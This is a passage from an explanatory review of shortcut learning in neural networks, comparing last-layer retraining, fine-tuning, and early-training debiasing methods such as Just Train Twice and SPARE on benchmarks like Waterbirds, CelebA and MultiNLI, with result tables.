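2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze all the others.
3. From held-out data, select equal numbers of examples from every group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut. This means keeping the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of each of the others.
4. Pass these examples through the frozen layers and record the activations.
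5. Fit a new linear layer that predicts the label from the activations, using logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with different random samples, and average the resulting weights.

The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune. The table shows the results on two image datasets and two text datasets. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut.

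| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. They fall because the shortcut helps on most examples from the original source, and the new layer uses it less.

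For comparison, group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-off group throughout training, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. It needs group labels for the whole training set, whereas last-layer retraining needs them only for the held-out examples.

These gains reflect behavioural unlearning. Last-layer retraining cannot cause representational forgetting because the frozen layers produce the same activations as before, so a probe would find the shortcut just as easily. In one Waterbirds network from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a linear classifier identified the background from these activations with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%.

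### What the features already contain

Last-layer retraining can only work if the network has learned the core feature despite relying on the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. They trained one network with p = 1, meaning that every bird in the training images appeared on the background typical of its class. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the backgrounds were removed, almost the same as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data.

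However, these networks, like most networks trained on Waterbirds, were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% for an ImageNet network in which only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. The repair therefore depends mostly on features that the network had before it was exposed to the shortcut. On CelebA, training on the target data improved the result for every model tested.

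Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with domino images provide better evidence about features learned alongside a shortcut, because the networks started from random weights. The shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the core feature was a harder digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. At p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, the researchers could decode the core feature almost as accurately as from a network trained without the shortcut. At p = 1, decoding still worked well for digits and clothing, even though the networks' own answers were wrong on every conflict image. It worked much less well for vehicles, the hardest of the three. If a shortcut is perfectly reliable and much simpler than the core feature, the network may not learn the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it.

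The features a network learns from ordinary photographs also limit how much retraining its last layer can help. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on a version of ImageNet that replaces each image's texture with the style of a painting. Training a whole network on those images from the start gave 81.4%.

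Methods that act throughout training may achieve less than they appear to. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% on Waterbirds, and group DRO gave 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Group DRO evidently improved how the last layer used the features rather than the features themselves. Results were similar on the other datasets, where no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points after retraining.

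### How the new layer ignores the shortcut

Qiu and colleagues could tell core neurons from shortcut neurons in their bit-string networks. They refitted the last layer on either the original data, with p = 0.9, or balanced data. The table gives the average size of the weights from each kind of neuron to the output.

| Last layer | Parity, core | Parity, shortcut | Staircase, core | Staircase, shortcut |
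|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Refitting on balanced data almost disconnected the shortcut neurons. The ratio of core to shortcut weights rose from 1.58 to 57 for parities and from 1.79 to 17 for staircases. These ratios are imprecise because the shortcut weights are rounded to two decimal places, and the true value for parities after refitting could be from about 38 to 115. The neurons themselves did not change, so they responded to the shortcut as strongly as before.

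The two-part model from earlier explains why the weights shrink. On balanced data (p = 0.5), its best shortcut margin is zero, so using the shortcut doesn't help a last layer fitted on that data, whether the core feature is strong or weak.

Under the same model, even imperfect balancing should help a lot. With a core margin of 2, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the best shortcut margin from 2.92 to 1.28. Qiu and colleagues indeed found that the first small amount of balanced data brought the largest improvement in one of the staircase tasks.

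Refitting on the original, biased data also reduced the shortcut's relative weight, though by much less. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages weights that add little. Another is that the core feature is available from the start of the refit, whereas in the original training the shortcut became available before the core feature.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data does little to stop the shortcut from coming back if the layer is later refitted on biased data. With a penalty on the weights, the best last layer normally depends only on the activations and the data, so refitting on biased data gives the same result with or without balanced retraining in between. In Qiu and colleagues' parity network, the shortcut weights would return from 0.01 to 0.16, though not to the original 0.97.

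### How many labelled examples are needed?

Someone has to label the shortcut in the balanced examples, which is expensive in fields such as medicine. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) tested how well last-layer retraining works with very few labels and proposed an alternative.

They assume that a single neuron usually responds to both core and shortcut features, which conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' finding of separate neurons. They therefore first train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the last hidden layer. This is a small network that rewrites the activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. The researchers measure how strongly each unit correlates with the shortcut's presence in the labelled images. They set the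 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the activations, and pass these to the original, unchanged last layer.

Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Half of the photographs of benign lesions showed a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5% of those of malignant lesions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Labelled images per group | Waterbirds, retraining | Waterbirds, muted units | ISIC, retraining | ISIC, muted units |
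|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 67.9% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 25 | 78.4% | 83.3% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 83.5% | 30.3% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 83.3% | 82.9% | 58.4% | 74.6% |
| 200 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 73.0% | 74.8% |

With 25 labelled images per group, last-layer retraining made the ISIC network worse. The retraining fits 2,048 weights to only 100 images, so many last layers fit them perfectly, including poor ones. Muting units avoids this problem because it uses the labels only to rank units. It even worked with labelled images from a single class, reaching 74.3% worst-group accuracy on ISIC with 25 benign lesions that had bandages and 25 that didn't.

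The advantage did not extend to every network. For AlexNet on Waterbirds with 25 labels per group, muting units raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%, while last-layer retraining reached 58.4%. Retraining also did better for AlexNet on ISIC with 200 labels per group, at 66.1% compared with 58.9% for muting.

Muting removes part of the shortcut signal before it reaches the last layer, so it is closer to representational forgetting than learning new output weights is. But Ahsan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether a probe could still find the shortcut in the reconstructed activations. The earlier layers still encode the shortcut either way.

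Rescaling the activations is another way to improve the linear step. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) concerns whitening, a transformation that gives the activations equal variance in every direction. Using whitening fits the theory of linear models, in which the model learns a shortcut faster at first because the variance along its direction is large.

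### Fine-tuning on data without the shortcut

Fine-tuning the whole network could change the features as well as the last layer. But in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a linear model to show why a shortcut can survive any amount of fine-tuning on data that do not contain it.

In a linear model of the digits, the output is v·c + u·s, where c is the digit class, s is the colour, and u and v are weights. Each training example changes u in proportion to the model's error times s. In greyscale images s is 0, so training on them never changes u. If the images are randomly coloured and the model is trained with squared loss, u shrinks exponentially towards zero. In general, gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only along directions that occur in the new data. Weight decay would also shrink u, but it shrinks useful weights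 too.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found a similar problem in nonlinear networks. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with its position indicating the class. In their main comparison, between 60% and 90% of the training images had a box. The box always indicated the correct class, so no training image contradicted the shortcut. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on 2,500 images without boxes.

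They tested the network on four versions of the test images to see what it relied on. The table shows accuracy when 80% of the original training images had boxes. In the last column, the photograph is random and the correct answer is the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores boxes should score about 10%.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Box with random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
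| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the boxes when they were present. With a small learning rate, it gave the class indicated by the box for 90.9% of random photographs. It did reasonably well on images without boxes, so a test on clean images alone would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had removed the shortcut.

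The poor result for last-layer retraining does not contradict Kirichenko and colleagues, because their method uses balanced data that contain the shortcut, while Lubana and colleagues retrained on images without it. Activations that respond to both a box and the matching object would still be useful on such images, and the last layer cannot learn from those images that boxes also trigger these activations.

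### Moving the network away from its old solution

Lubana and colleagues explain the failure of ordinary fine-tuning by comparing a network's weights before and after. They take points on the straight line between the two sets of weights,

(1 − t) × old weights + t × new weights

with t between 0 and 1, and measure the loss at each point. If the loss never rises above what one would expect from the two ends, the networks are linearly connected. They conjecture that two networks which are not linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons, must rely on different features. They support this with a proof for a simple network with one hidden layer and with experiments on larger ones.

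At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and responded to boxes in much the same way. A large learning rate broke the connection and made the network's answers independent of the boxes. This fits Barsbey and colleagues' evidence that high learning rates reduce shortcut bias, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such rates are also likely to damage the useful features learned in the original training.

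When every original training image had a box, however, fine-tuning changed what the network relied on even at a small learning rate. The network had learned to ignore the objects entirely, so it had to develop new features to classify images without boxes.

Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images. The first pushes the new network away from the old solution. It takes random points on the line between the old and new weights and raises the loss there on images with boxes, up to a limit of 1. The second reduces the distance between a class's average activations with and without boxes. The method therefore needs some of the original images as well as the clean ones.

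On CIFAR-10, the method made accuracy almost the same whether images had correct boxes, random boxes or no boxes. On CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together indicated the class, the method was only partly successful. With boxes on 80% of the original images, accuracy was 34.6% without boxes, 69.3% with correct boxes and 23.0% with random boxes.

Lubana and colleagues describe the resulting representations as completely invariant to the boxes, but the comparison shows this only for the network's answers, because it reports accuracy and does not probe the representations for the box. Matching the average activations of each class may well remove some information about the shortcut, but individual images could still differ in ways that a probe would detect. The comparison also does not include further training on images with boxes, which would show whether the network starts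 relying on them again.

### Fine-tuning on data that contradict the shortcut

Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the result, and adapted it to other image tasks. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified image caused the network to misclassify it. When the new training data contained no squares, the network remained sensitive to them after only its last layer was retrained and, to a lesser extent, after all layers were fine-tuned. How often the square had appeared in the original data made no consistent difference.

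Then they added squares at random to the new training images, equally often in every class. Fine-tuning all the layers now removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. This is the clearest evidence that later training can undo reliance on a shortcut. It also suggests that retraining the last layer is not always enough, perhaps because the square disturbs activations that the last layer needs for the new task.

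The square may be unusually easy to unlearn. With architectures other than ResNet-18, fine-tuning all layers seemed to give more protection even when the new data contained no squares. A natural shortcut in photographs of faces was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues trained networks to classify faces from CelebA as old or young, using 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, so gender predicted the correct label for 80% of the images. They then fine-tuned the networks on new images, 2,500 from each of the four groups.

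The networks were still more sensitive to gender than ones trained on balanced data from the start, whether fine-tuning updated only the last layer or all of them. Unlike a yellow square, gender affects much of a face, including features that also help to judge age. This may have made gender and age harder to separate during fine-tuning, although the experiment doesn't establish that. Fine-tuning also stopped after a fixed 20 passes through the data, so longer training might have removed more of the bias.

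Shortcuts that nobody planted can survive in the same way. In ImageNet, a chain-like pattern predicts the class "chain-link fence". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, then overlaid the pattern on the test images. This shifted the network's answers heavily towards certain classes, but had no such effect on a network trained only on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning data gave the fine-tuned network no chance to learn that the pattern was irrelevant.

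These tests all measure behaviour, so they show that fine-tuning on balanced data can change a network's answers, but not whether the shortcut has disappeared from its activations.

### Which layers have to change?

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* measures how much each part of a network contributes to the damage from a shortcut. Nikita Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov divided image networks into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained one network on clean data, in which the shortcut was uninformative, and another on matching data with a shortcut (p above 0.99). In hybrid networks, they trained some blocks on clean data and the others on shortcut data. All the networks started from ImageNet weights.

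They compared the hybrids' errors on clean test data to work out how much each block contributed. The resulting shares for ResNet-18 imply the following error rates for the two hybrids in which only the last layer was trained on different data.

| Dataset | All layers clean | Shortcut features, clean last layer | Clean features, shortcut last layer | All layers shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a digit in the corner | 4.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% | 25.3% |
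| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 7.4% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 19.4% |

A clean last layer on top of shortcut features removed 67% to 80% of the extra errors, or 67% to 88% across all four architectures. This approximates what last-layer retraining can achieve, although here the last layer learned alongside the others rather than afterwards. The remaining errors come from features that the earlier layers didn't learn or preserve, which a new last layer can't restore.

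Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute most of what they call forgetting of the core feature to the last layer. That layer only reads features from the layer below, so much of this forgetting is a failure to use the core feature rather than a loss of information about it. The fifth block accounts for 11% to 30% of the forgetting, and its share is more likely to reflect lost information. The first four blocks account for less than 9%.

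Where a network encodes a shortcut depends on the dataset. When the shortcut was a digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, a small transformer did about 80% of the encoding in its second and third blocks. When the shortcut was gender in CelebA, 59% of the encoding happened in the fifth block. Retraining the early layers would therefore suit some shortcuts but not others.

The hybrids with clean features made few or no additional errors, even though their last layers trained on data where the shortcut was almost perfectly reliable. This seems to conflict with the relapse in the biography experiment by Orgad and colleagues, where most of the gender bias came back.

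One plausible reason is the quality of the core feature. On Waterbirds, clean features allow nearly perfect classification, so using the shortcut would barely reduce a last layer's loss. A biography often leaves some doubt about a person's occupation, so gender has more influence. CelebA, where even the clean network had a 5.9% error rate, also showed the largest relapse of the three image datasets. If this explanation is right, learning the core feature well does more to prevent relapse than erasing the shortcut.

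However, the hybrids' clean layers had never learned from the shortcut data. A more direct test would be to start with a network that had relied on a shortcut, fine-tune all its layers on balanced data, then retrain it on the biased data and compare how quickly it relapses with how quickly a network new to the shortcut learns it.

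## Can the early phase be used to find the examples a shortcut gets wrong?

Balanced data can correct a network's answers, but someone first has to find the minority examples. If a network follows the shortcut first and learns the core feature noticeably later, its early mistakes should help identify those examples with little extra work. Several methods use an early network in this way to reweight or select data for further training, usually of a new network. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether training has a distinct shortcut phase than about whether a network unlearns a shortcut on its own.

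### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest of these methods:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect all the training examples it misclassifies (the error set).
3. Build a new training set that repeats each of these examples many times and contains every other example once.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this set.

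They chose the number of epochs and repeats that gave the final network the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data. Its last two columns show how well the error set captured the group on which ordinary training did worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of worst group in error set | Share of error set from worst group |
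|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

The error sets contained most of the worst group but also many other examples. On Waterbirds, the published figures imply that about 53% of the error set were waterbirds on water, which are majority examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that the early network gets these wrong because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when these images were not repeated. Some of the method's benefit on Waterbirds therefore comes from repeating images from a rare class, which has nothing to do with when the network learns the shortcut.

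The first network can also stop training too early or too late. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when that network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and it got worse with fewer or more. A network that trains too long can memorise the exceptions, which empties the error set. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* suggests a lower limit on training time, which is the length of the first phase it describes. Before that phase ends, the network's mistakes may have little to do with the minority group.

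Finding the right moment requires group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned the method for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, though, labels for just 119 validation images were enough.

### Grouping examples by early outputs

SPARE, the method that builds on the linear approximation of early training, looks at the size of the network's outputs and not only at its mistakes. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, model each input as a core vector plus a shortcut vector plus noise. They prove that, early in training, the outputs for examples of the positive class satisfy, roughly,

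majority output ≥ rt(S + noise) + b

minority output ≤ rt(−S + noise) + b

S = (shortcut strength)² · (K − k)/n

Here t is the number of steps, r is a constant that includes the learning rate, and n is the number of training examples. Each majority group has at least K examples and each minority group at most k. The term b is the same for the whole class and includes the contribution of the core feature. The result requires the same conditions on the network and the amount of data as the linear approximation. It holds for all but a small share of examples, and that share shrinks as the input dimension grows.

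Because b is the same for both groups, the separation doesn't require the core feature to be learned later. Take a linear model of the coloured digits with p = 0.9 and two equally strong features. After the first step, its output is proportional to c + 0.8·s, where c is the digit class and s is the colour. High digits get 1.8 in the majority and 0.2 in the minority. Both values are positive, so the model makes no mistakes and Just Train Twice would have an empty error set. The two groups are still easy to tell apart by their outputs.

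Yang and colleagues also analyse the approximating linear model after it has converged. If the shortcut is much less noisy relative to its strength than the core feature, the shortcut almost entirely determines the model's output for majority examples. This result requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the training set grows, so it does not cover a minority that stays at 10%.

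SPARE trains a network for an epoch or two, then clusters the examples of each class by the network's outputs. It continues training with batches that sample more often from small clusters. When the clusters are poorly separated, it gives small clusters even more weight than equal representation would.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Their coloured-digit dataset has five classes and p = 0.995. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car.

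| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE did better than group DRO, even though group DRO had the true group labels. On Waterbirds, it took 76 minutes, compared with about nine hours for Just Train Twice. It also did better than Just Train Twice partly because it found the right groups more often. On CelebA, the groups from Just Train Twice matched hair colour, which is the class being predicted, more closely than gender, while SPARE's matched gender.

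The experiments follow the theory less closely than they appear to. Yang and colleagues used group-labelled validation data to choose which of the first two epochs to use for clustering. For CelebA, they clustered the activations below the last layer instead of the outputs because this gave better results. All the networks except the one for coloured digits were pretrained on ImageNet.

A test on a nine-class subset of ImageNet avoids the last problem, because the network started from random weights and nobody had planted a shortcut. Clusters from epoch 8 showed that the network associated green leaves with insects. SPARE then raised accuracy on the minority of frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%, and on the minority of insect images from 91.7% to 92.9%. Just Train Twice matched SPARE on those frog images but lowered accuracy on those insect images to 75.0%. The researchers labelled the backgrounds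 only after SPARE had found this shortcut, so the test could not reveal shortcuts that SPARE misses.

### The layer where an answer settles

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, look for shortcuts by measuring how many layers a network needs to recognise an example. At each layer, they classify the example using the labels of the training examples with the most similar activations. The example's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes. The average prediction depth over a dataset measures how hard the task is for a particular network.

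They argue that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier than the core feature. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on domino images in which both halves always predicted the label (p = 1), then blanked out the shortcut half. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
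| Clothing (3.9) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Characters marked by a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

The last figure varied a lot between runs. Also, a blank half does not contradict the core feature, so a network that used both halves could still score 99%. Images whose halves conflict would have been a stricter test. The finding is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' result that shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature also slow learning, because those shortcuts were still slightly easier than the core feature.

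Murali and colleagues then used prediction depth to detect a shortcut in chest X-rays. The task was to recognise a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. After one epoch, many examples already had settled answers at layers 4 and 40 of a DenseNet-121, which is suspicious for a task that radiologists find difficult. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant details. The trained network ranked a patient with a collapsed lung above a healthy one 94% of the time if the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, but only 74% otherwise.

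The number of examples that settled at these two layers stayed nearly constant through the rest of training. This suggests that the shortcut remained readable there, but not how much the final answer depended on it. Examples can also settle early without a shortcut, as MNIST digits do when they are the core feature, so someone has to judge whether the task should be that easy.

### Keeping a tenth of the data

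In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) use the early phase to choose a small training set. They train one network to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight to the lowest-loss examples after each epoch. They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second's outputs. The second network gains little from repeating what the first has learned, which pushes it towards the core feature.

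The method gives each example two scores, its average loss over training under each network. These averages take less compute than measuring memorisation, which is how much a network's answer on an example depends on having trained on it, and serve as a substitute for it. The method first selects examples with a high loss under the shortcut network, because these are likely to be minority examples. It fills the remaining places according to how difficult the core feature appears to be.

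An ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the data. That 10% is about 480 images, enough to include all 240 minority images and an equal number from the majority. A random selection balanced using the true group labels did slightly better, at 92.7%, which suggests that much of the gain on Waterbirds comes from the balance itself. Accuracy also rose from 56.6% to 83.4% on coloured digits, and from 73.2% to 79.4% and from 66.0% to 84.3% on two other image datasets.

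Fazla and Hashemi also state when early losses should reveal the groups. In their theoretical model, there is an early period in which majority examples have a lower loss than random guessing gives and minority examples a higher one, provided that

shortcut strength × (2p − 1) > core strength

At p = 0.9 the shortcut must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature, and at p = 0.6 more than 5 times. The linear model made no early mistakes on the coloured digits with equally strong features because they don't meet this condition.

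### When both features are learned together

Qiu and colleagues tested Just Train Twice and SPARE on two datasets whose shortcuts are harder to learn than usual. The first is their harder staircase task (p = 0.9), which has a shortcut of degree 10 and a core feature of degree 14. The second is a set of domino images (p = 0.95) in which the core feature is cat versus dog and the shortcut is truck versus car.

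After every epoch they compared the inferred minority group, A, with the true one, B, using the Jaccard score:

Jaccard score = number of examples in both A and B / number in A or B or both

A perfect match scores 1. If B has 100 examples and a method selects 150, of which 80 are correct, the score is 80/170, or 0.47. On both harder datasets, the score stayed below 0.5 throughout training. But on the parity data, where the network clearly learned the shortcut first, the methods identified the minority.

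A method can work despite a low score. Liu and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds imply a score of only about 0.31 for the two minority groups combined, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points. Qiu and colleagues provide stronger evidence of failure. When they repeated the examples in the best group that any early network had produced, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the domino images, where guessing would give 50%.

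They also measured the final correlation with the core feature on balanced data, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Hard staircase | Hard domino |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shortcut correlation | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Debiasing methods | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All the debiasing methods did worse than no debiasing, probably because the early network had already learned part of the core feature. Its mistakes therefore included many examples on which the partly learned feature gave the wrong answer. Repeating those examples trains the next network to rely less on the core feature as well as the shortcut. Retraining the last layer helped because it used true group labels and didn't depend on the order in which the network learned the features.

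SPARE's guarantee does not carry over to staircases. The network at first learns only the low-degree terms of both features, so examples with similar early outputs may belong to different groups. Learning also may not divide into a shortcut phase and a core phase, even when the shortcut is a single bit. The XOR study used such a shortcut and found shortcut and core learning entangled at the very start of training, and again in simulations with a fixed minority share.

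Qiu and colleagues attribute the methods' earlier success to unusually easy shortcuts in popular benchmarks, such as a colour or a handwritten 0 or 1. Reliance on these shortcuts spikes early in training, and the methods can exploit that spike. On the real datasets they tested, the inferred groups matched the true ones poorly. That fits Liu and colleagues' results on MultiNLI, where only 2.2% of the error set came from the worst group and the improvement was smallest.

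SPARE's developers seem to accept much of this criticism. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), which two of them co-wrote, describes existing evaluations as limited to very simple cases with shortcuts that networks learn very early. It reports that methods that infer groups have more difficulty when shortcuts are learned more slowly or datasets have more groups. UrbanCars adds groups, but SPARE could still separate them after two epochs, so the dataset does not test a shortcut that takes about as long to learn as the core feature.

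## What has been observed in large image and language models?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the shortcut or at least knew what it was, so they could count how often it matched the correct label. Ordinary photographs and web text contain many shortcuts, some of them unnoticed, and researchers rarely measure how often any of them matches the correct label. Without that measurement, they can't distinguish shortcut bias from reasonable use of a helpful cue. A model that stops relying on one shortcut may also have switched to another that nobody is testing.

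Some researchers avoid the problem by constructing the data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), for example, compares training methods on synthetic tasks with the rate of the spurious pattern set to 10% or 90%. Studies of natural data usually rely only on the model's answers, so they provide evidence mostly about behavioural unlearning and little about representational forgetting.

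### Simple features in image networks

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and examined when the features of the finished network had appeared. They extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the activations of the last hidden layer, and tested how well a linear probe could recover each one from earlier layers:

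complexity = 1 − average decodability across layers

The simplest features responded to things like sky, sea and watermarks, and the most complex to whiskers and insect legs. A second score, averaged over epochs instead of layers, measures how late in training a feature became decodable. The correlation between the two scores was close to 0.5, so complex features tended to appear later, but with many exceptions.

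The researchers also measured each feature's importance, meaning its average contribution to the network's output. Importance was unrelated to complexity after the first epoch, but by the last epoch the network relied mainly on simple features. The most important 1% of features also became simpler during training, meaning that a probe could read them from earlier layers.

This looks like the opposite of an early bias that fades, although a simple feature is not necessarily a shortcut. A core feature also becomes "simpler" by this measure if the network learns to compute it in fewer layers. Because the timing analysis traces only features of the finished network, it would also miss a shortcut that the network learned early and then forgot.

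In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues came closer to testing for unlearning. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, then made a kind of conflict image by editing test images to match the simplest statistics of another class. These statistics were the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The edits changed each image as little as possible, so a photograph of a bird could have the simple statistics of trucks but keep much of its finer structure.

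Early in training, the networks often classified the edited images by their statistics. After about 1,000 steps, one family of networks assigned over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the class that the statistics indicated, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By the end of training, after about 65,000 steps, the networks were much less sensitive to these statistics, and the share often fell below 10%. This is behavioural unlearning on natural images, and it happened without any change in the training data. The effect was very small on MNIST, perhaps because simple statistics alone are enough to produce recognisable digits.

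### Word statistics in language models

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It can make crude predictions from how common each token is (unigram frequency) or how often one token follows another (bigram frequency). Belrose and colleagues looked for these strategies in the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They generated random text with the same unigram or bigram frequencies as the training data but no other structure, and measured each model's loss on it throughout pretraining.

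The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point and the rise show that the models' predictions first matched simple word statistics and then moved away from them. Late in training, the largest model's loss decreased from the start of a random sequence to its end, which suggests that it was working out the statistics from the sequence itself rather than returning to its early strategy. In the smaller models, the loss eventually rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity to keep the early statistics while smaller models forget them, but measuring the loss can't confirm this.

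*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a similar order in over 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from three architectures. The models' predictions correlated most strongly with the frequencies of single words at first, then of two-word sequences, and so on up to five words. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

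Three simple measures (a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. This figure doesn't measure shortcut bias, because word frequencies help to predict the next word, so an ideal model's predictions would correlate with them too.

### Longer fine-tuning and the exceptions

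The clearest evidence that longer training helps comes from a study of the word-overlap shortcut, which Mendelson and Belinkov also studied. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI's 393,000 sentence pairs. They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset in which word overlap is high but the second sentence follows from the first only half the time.

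BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. It reached 62.5% on HANS with this longer fine-tuning, compared with 53.8% in an earlier study that used the usual short fine-tuning, but pretraining had an even larger effect than fine-tuning length.

| Model | Text used in pretraining | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
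|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
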